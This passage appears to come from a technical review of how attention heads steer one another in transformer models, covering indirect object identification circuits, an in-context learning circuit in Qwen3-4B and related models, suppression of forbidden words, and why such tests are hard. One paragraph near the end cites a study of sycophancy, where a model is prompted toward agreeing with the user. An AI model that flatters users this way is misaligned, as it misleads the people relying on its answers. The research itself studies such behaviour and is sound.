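The third name cannot change how the head scores the first two. The reported pattern is an average over sequences, and such an average can mislead. Suppose the head scores John 3 higher than Mary, and the third position 2 higher than the others. Leaving out the two markers, its attention is

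| Sequence | First name | Second name | Third name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John Mary John | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Mary John Mary | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

In both sequences, the head gives John's first mention 20 times the weight of Mary's, whichever name repeats. On average, the head seems to attend more to the second name, which does not repeat, but a fixed bias toward some names and a bias toward the third position are together enough to produce this pattern. When Adhikari gave all the names the same embedding, the head attended mainly to the third position, which supports this simpler explanation.

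The two-layer model works differently. At the third name, its first head attends to the earlier names according to which of them has repeated, and the second head uses the result. To test how, Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. The abstract attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys, but these figures suggest it depends mainly on queries and values.

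These figures are also crude. Random guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so when a model is almost always wrong, subtracting the output has pushed it toward the wrong answer as well as removing information. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes. The experiment still shows that a model with a second layer may learn to use composition for a task that one layer can do. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small could have arisen in the same way, without being the only possible solution.

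Some tasks do require composition. *Attention with Markov* studies transformers that must learn from the text itself which symbol tends to follow which. Models with two or more layers consistently develop an induction head to do this, while single-layer models cannot form one because the head's keys depend on an earlier layer.

### What a fixed template hides

The 60 sequences make IOI easier because the repeated name is always in third place, so a head can subtract whatever is there without detecting a repetition. Without position information, the two-head model reached only about 70%. Adhikari also trained and tested on the same 60 sequences, so it is unclear whether the models would handle a new name or an extra word.

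In ordinary text, the name to suppress can be anywhere, so a model has to find it before lowering its logit. In Pythia, head 8.9 attends less to the second "John" when the first MLP's output is replaced with its output from a sentence without a repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin found that the direct connection from that MLP to the head accounts for none of this drop, so other components must pass the information on. If they pass on the fact that "John" has occurred before, at least one of them has to be an attention head, since MLPs cannot compare two positions. A head that suppresses a name directly would then still depend on an earlier head to direct its attention.

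## What has been found in larger models

The best evidence that some heads steer others comes from GPT-2 small, which is far smaller than current language models. Some results come from models with more than a billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues found S-inhibition heads acting on name movers in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Franco and colleagues traced indirect object identification (IOI) in Gemma 2 2B, but both results concern the task already studied in GPT-2 small. Richard Wang's map shows strong couplings between heads in Pythia-6.9B, but these were computed from the weights alone.

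### Learning labels from the prompt

The most detailed study of a different task in larger models is *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Gao and Gao wrote prompts that pair sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints. Each prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. They studied versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B without instruction training.

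In Qwen3-4B, the heads divide the work like this:

| Role | Heads | Function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token heads | 16, in layers 1 to 9 | attend from a label to earlier copies of it |
| Writers | about 20, in layers 10 to 23 | add the class of each example sentence to the stream at its label |
| Pooling heads | in layers 20 to 23 | tell the final arrow whether any label has repeated |
| Query heads | 22.10 and 23.26 | write the class of the new sentence at the final arrow |
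| Readers | about 90, in upper layers | attend from the arrow to labels of the matching class and copy them |
| Brakes | 24, in layers 22 to 34 | lower the logit of the most recent label |
| Copiers | in layers 30 to 35 | turn what the readers collected into logits |

The readers act much like the name movers in IOI. The brakes resemble negative heads, since they work against a label that other heads are copying. Gao and Gao measure performance by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. Ablating the 24 brakes raises the margin by 1.39 nats and leaves the model biased toward whichever label came last, while ablating 24 random heads raises it by 0.22. This shows that the brakes suppress logits, but not whether they attend to a label because the model is predicting it, as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does with tokens.

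### Two tests of composition

The residual stream at each label has to hold both the label and the class of the sentence before it. Gao and Gao separated the two by changing the prompt and patching only the keys or only the values that eight reader heads use at the labels. The table gives the change in Qwen's margin.

| Change to the prompt | Patched keys | Patched values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence now belongs to the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |
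| The two labels trade places throughout | +0.56 | −2.16 |

The sentence's class therefore affects where the readers attend, and the label's identity affects what they copy. This is key composition, as in the induction circuit, except that the match depends on a class instead of a token. The evidence links the readers only to the writers as a group, because no single writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of them does no more harm than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

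The test of query composition is closer to the S-inhibition experiments. Gao and Gao took the outputs of query heads 22.10 and 23.26 from a prompt whose final sentence belonged to the other class. Inserting them changed the margin by −0.53, which is 40% of the effect of changing the sentence. When they repeated the patch while holding all attention queries in layers 24 to 35 at their original values, the margin changed by only −0.04. A query can influence the answer only by changing where its head attends, so these two heads affect the margin almost entirely by redirecting later heads.

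This is good evidence of steering in a model with four billion parameters. However, the experiment held the queries of whole layers at once, so it doesn't show how much each reader's attention moved. The concentration in two heads is also specific to Qwen, since SmolLM3 and Llama spread the same step over many heads.

### Inhibiting attention to the first token

When no label has repeated, Qwen's readers attend mostly to the first token and copy nothing useful. Repetition adds a direction that Gao and Gao call the gate to the residual stream at the final arrow. The gate lowers the readers' attention scores for the first token.

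The gate inhibits the default position, which is the first token, rather than a wrong answer. Suppose a reader gives two matching labels a score of 2, two other labels a score of 0 and the first token a score of 5. Ignoring all other tokens, the first token gets 90% of the attention and the matching labels get 9%. If the first token's score falls by 3.65, its share drops to 19% and the matching labels' share rises to 72%. Gao and Gao measured a drop of this size in reader 29.11, relative to its score for the matching labels, when they added the gate direction at its natural strength. A random direction of the same length changed the readers' scores by at most 0.2.

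Ablating the 16 duplicate-token heads that supply the signal raised head 29.11's attention to the first token from 0.21 to 0.40, but it did not raise the attention of heads 24.21 and 22.20 to that token. The duplicate-token heads therefore control some of the heads that read their signal more than others.

To see how much of the gate's effect goes through the readers' queries, Gao and Gao used prompts without repeated labels, ablated the duplicate-token heads and added the gate direction by hand. Head 29.11's attention to the first token fell from 0.91 to 0.37. When they removed the direction from the queries of 20 readers only, that attention rose to 0.51. They estimate that a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer goes through the readers' queries when measured from the unmodified model, or 35% to 39% when measured from the model with the duplicate-token heads already ablated.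 They did not identify the route the rest of the effect takes.

In Llama, by contrast, ablating 16 heads that score highly on a standard induction test shifts the attention of its middle-layer reader heads from the first token to the labels and raises the margin by about a nat. In the intact model, these 16 heads evidently keep the readers from attending to the labels. This is the clearest case in these three models of one group of heads inhibiting another's attention, though ablation alone can't show whether the effect is direct.

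### The sets of 107 and 111 heads

Gao and Gao also asked whether the heads they had named could produce the answer by themselves. They first collected 95 heads in SmolLM3 and 94 in Llama, then tested other heads one at a time and added 12 and 17 more, respectively. The 12 added in SmolLM3 are four readers, seven query heads and one "sink head", which attends mainly to the first token. Of the 17 added in Llama, they identify seven as readers and eight as query heads.

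The final sets contain 107 and 111 heads, or 19% and 17% of all heads in the two models. The IOI circuit makes up a similar share of GPT-2 small, at 18%. The labels were rare words or symbols such as "foo". The next table shows how the margin changes when the outputs of all heads outside the set at the final arrow are replaced with an average or with outputs from another prompt.

| Model | Labels | Named heads, others averaged | Named heads, others from another prompt | Random heads of equal number |
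| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3, 107 heads | rare words | +1.77 | +0.59 | −1.07 |
| SmolLM3, 107 heads | symbols | +1.19 | +0.62 | −0.74 |
| Llama, 111 heads | rare words | +0.84 | +0.68 | −0.77 |
| Llama, 111 heads | symbols | +0.25 | +0.09 | −0.30 |

The named heads are clearly better than random ones, but they don't quite reproduce the model's behaviour, because they give the right label a larger margin than the full model does. Many of the unnamed heads reduce this margin. Ablating those in layers 18 to 29 of SmolLM3 raises it by 2.20 for rare words. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion would count a gap in either direction as an error.

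The replacement also applies only at the final arrow. All the heads, including those that prepare the labels, ran normally at every earlier position. The sets are therefore enough to produce the answer from an already processed prompt, but this does not show that they can do the whole task alone.

### Specialised heads and a diffuse remainder

In Qwen, part of the circuit can't be traced to particular heads. Ablating all the unnamed heads in layers 0 to 19 at the final arrow lowers the margin for rare words by roughly 0.3, from 1.14. But when Gao and Gao ablated the 640 heads in those layers one at a time, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02. They describe the early contribution as the sum of six hundred effects of a few thousandths each, and treat it as the stage that determines the class of the new sentence.

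"Sum" is used loosely here. Six hundred effects of 0.003 in the same direction would add up to 1.8, which means many of them must cancel out. Individual effects also don't always predict the joint effect. In layers 22 and 23, ablating the unnamed heads together caused a drop of 0.36, while their separate effects added up to only 0.01.

A circuit can use a few heads for one step and many for another because the steps have different requirements. The class of a sentence is a simple signal, and two heads can write it into the residual stream for dozens of later components to read. Changing the logits takes more heads. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 to the logit margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven.

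Gao and Gao use this limit to explain why there are so many readers, but it applies only to what a head writes directly to the logits. Most of the readers' effect passes through later heads and MLPs. When Gao and Gao ablated 17 of the 20 main readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four, the loss for rare-word labels shrank only from 0.89 to 0.46. The ablated readers must have carried information that the other three did not. Limited output strength is therefore at most part of the explanation.

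The number of heads that matter also depends on the labels. When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", Gao and Gao had to add 110 heads to Qwen's set, bringing it to 189. When the labels are arbitrary symbols, the added heads attend in much the same way but barely affect the answer.

### The same circuit at four sizes

Gao and Gao searched for readers and brakes in four Qwen3 models to see what changes with size. They also swapped meaningful labels, so that food sentences were labeled "animal" and animal sentences "food". A positive margin on these prompts means the model follows the examples over the ordinary meaning of the words.

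| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Largest reader's effect, share of margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Effect of adding the gate direction | +1.75 | +0.95 | +0.25 | +1.11 |
| Margin with exchanged labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |

All four models have the same kinds of parts. Gao and Gao say that bigger models spread the reading over more heads, but bigger models also have more heads to test. Readers make up 24% of the tested heads in the smallest model and 16% in the largest. The largest reader's share of the work also falls modestly, which is better evidence that the work becomes less concentrated.

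Suppression seems to grow with model size. The heads that suppress the ordinary meaning of the labels lower its contribution by 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. This reduction and the margin on exchanged labels both rise with each increase in size, but that is only a correlation across four models from one family. The effect of the gate shows no such trend.

### Instructions not to mention a word

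Another kind of suppression occurs when a prompt forbids a word. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." They then disabled the heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time and measured the probability of the forbidden word.

A few heads had large effects, of up to 4 logits in either direction. The strongest suppressing heads were mostly in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads in layers 12 to 17. Mann and colleagues attribute at least 80% of the amplification to 15 to 20 heads. By their count, 29.7% of heads suppressed the word, 26.7% amplified it and 43.7% were neutral, although they write that the vast majority had essentially no impact. The distribution therefore has a few strong heads and many weak ones.

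One interpretation of the layer order is that earlier heads suppress the word and later heads partly reverse that suppression. Disabling one head at a time can't test this, because it measures each head's total effect on the word, not whether later heads respond to earlier ones. For example, a suppressing head in layer 10 could lower the word's logit directly, or it could redirect an amplifying head in layer 15.

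It is also unclear how much the prohibition itself matters, because the neutral prompts leave out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. A model might make "sheep" more likely through ordinary copying, just because the word has recently appeared.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared "Do not mention white bear" with "Include white bear in the description", so the concept appears in both prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, average attention to the concept was slightly *lower* when the prompt prohibited it, at about 1.0% compared with 1.2%. (Their text gives the first figure as 0.001, but their table implies 0.010.)

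Some heads gave the forbidden concept more attention than they gave the requested one. The difference was 6.8 percentage points for head 14.4, and the other large increases were in layers 8 to 15. Heads 14.4 and 20.3 stood out in a comparison with prompts that forbade something unrelated, but that comparison had only seven pairs of prompts.

Ramnauth and Scassellati measured attention without intervening on it and describe their evidence as correlational. A head that attends to "white bear" could lower those words' logits, raise them, or pass information to another head, depending on its OV circuit. The layers they report overlap with those of the strong heads in Mann and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different versions of Llama, and neither tested the same heads with both methods.

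### Where tests of control are missing

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, shows that measured attention can be a misleading guide to a head's effect on the output. Of the heads examined, head 26.12 changed its attention most when the prompt encouraged the model to agree with the user, yet removing it barely changed the output. Its shift in attention resulted from earlier processing.

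Many studies intervene on heads but measure only the effect on the model's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), for example, replaces one head's output at the last token. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) labels heads "routers" based on how much accuracy drops when their output is replaced. This doesn't test whether they control other heads, although the name suggests they do.

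Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, disabled one middle-layer head in each of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which weakened the contributions of most of the later heads tested. A later head's contribution can fall because the head attends to different positions or because it reads different information from the same ones, so this result alone does not show that the disabled head affected where later heads attend.

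None of these studies patches one head's output into a single later head's query or key and records the change in that head's attention. Gao and Gao come closest, but their patches involve pairs or groups of heads, or a direction to which several heads contribute. None of the studies runs even a group-level test of this kind for the suppression of forbidden words.

### Why these tests are hard

A model with L layers of H heads has H² · L(L − 1)/2 pairs of one earlier-layer head and one later-layer head. Llama 3 8B has 507,904 such pairs and Qwen3-4B has 645,120, compared with 9,504 in GPT-2 small. Working backward from the answer reduces the number of pairs to test, but by less when 90 readers each have a small effect. In Qwen, ablating any single head changes the margin by at most 0.14. Recording a later head's attention would be a more sensitive test than checking whether the answer changes.

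Many recent models also share keys and values between heads. If head h belongs to group g, its score before any position encoding is

```
score_h(d, s) = x_dᵀ W_Q,hᵀ W_K,g x_s
```

Each head has its own W_Q, but all heads in the group share the same W_K. Researchers can therefore still patch one head's query, but changing a key affects the whole group. For this reason, *Weight Patching* (2026), a method that replaces parts of a model's weights, leaves shared key and value weights out of its single-head tests. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, avoids the problem by recomputing one head's scores with new keys while the other three heads in its group keep the old ones.

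Sharing key-value heads can also make a circuit look more concentrated than it is. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that removing one head disrupts IOI by at least 80% in three Qwen2.5 models, while the same disruption takes two to five removals in Pythia models. But the "head" removed in Qwen is a key-value head shared by six or seven query heads, so the count alone doesn't show that Qwen's circuit is smaller. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, and ablating that layer also nearly eliminates factual recall, so the effect looks more like general damage than the loss of a head specific to IOI.

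Rotary position embeddings leave a head without a single QK matrix. They affect some dimensions more than others, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates, so two heads may compose strongly at one distance between tokens and weakly at another. Experiments on prompts can avoid this problem by patching queries after the position encoding, provided the two prompts line up token by token. Qwen3 also rescales each head's queries and keys, so an attention score does not split exactly into separate contributions from earlier heads.

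Heads in larger models may not each have a single role. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by type of operation. About 60% of the attention went to default positions such as the first token. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. Researchers who test a head on one kind of prompt could easily mistake one of its functions for its only one.

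Finally, self-repair can hide a controller's effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) addresses this by varying the strength of an intervention. In its IOI test, the strength ranged from a quarter to four times a full swap of the name movers' output. The choice of replacement output also affects the measured result. Gao and Gao at first took replacement outputs from the same prompt with different labels, and Qwen's named heads appeared to outperform the full model by 0.49 nats. With outputs from a different prompt that used the same labels, the heads fell 0.28 nats short of the full model.
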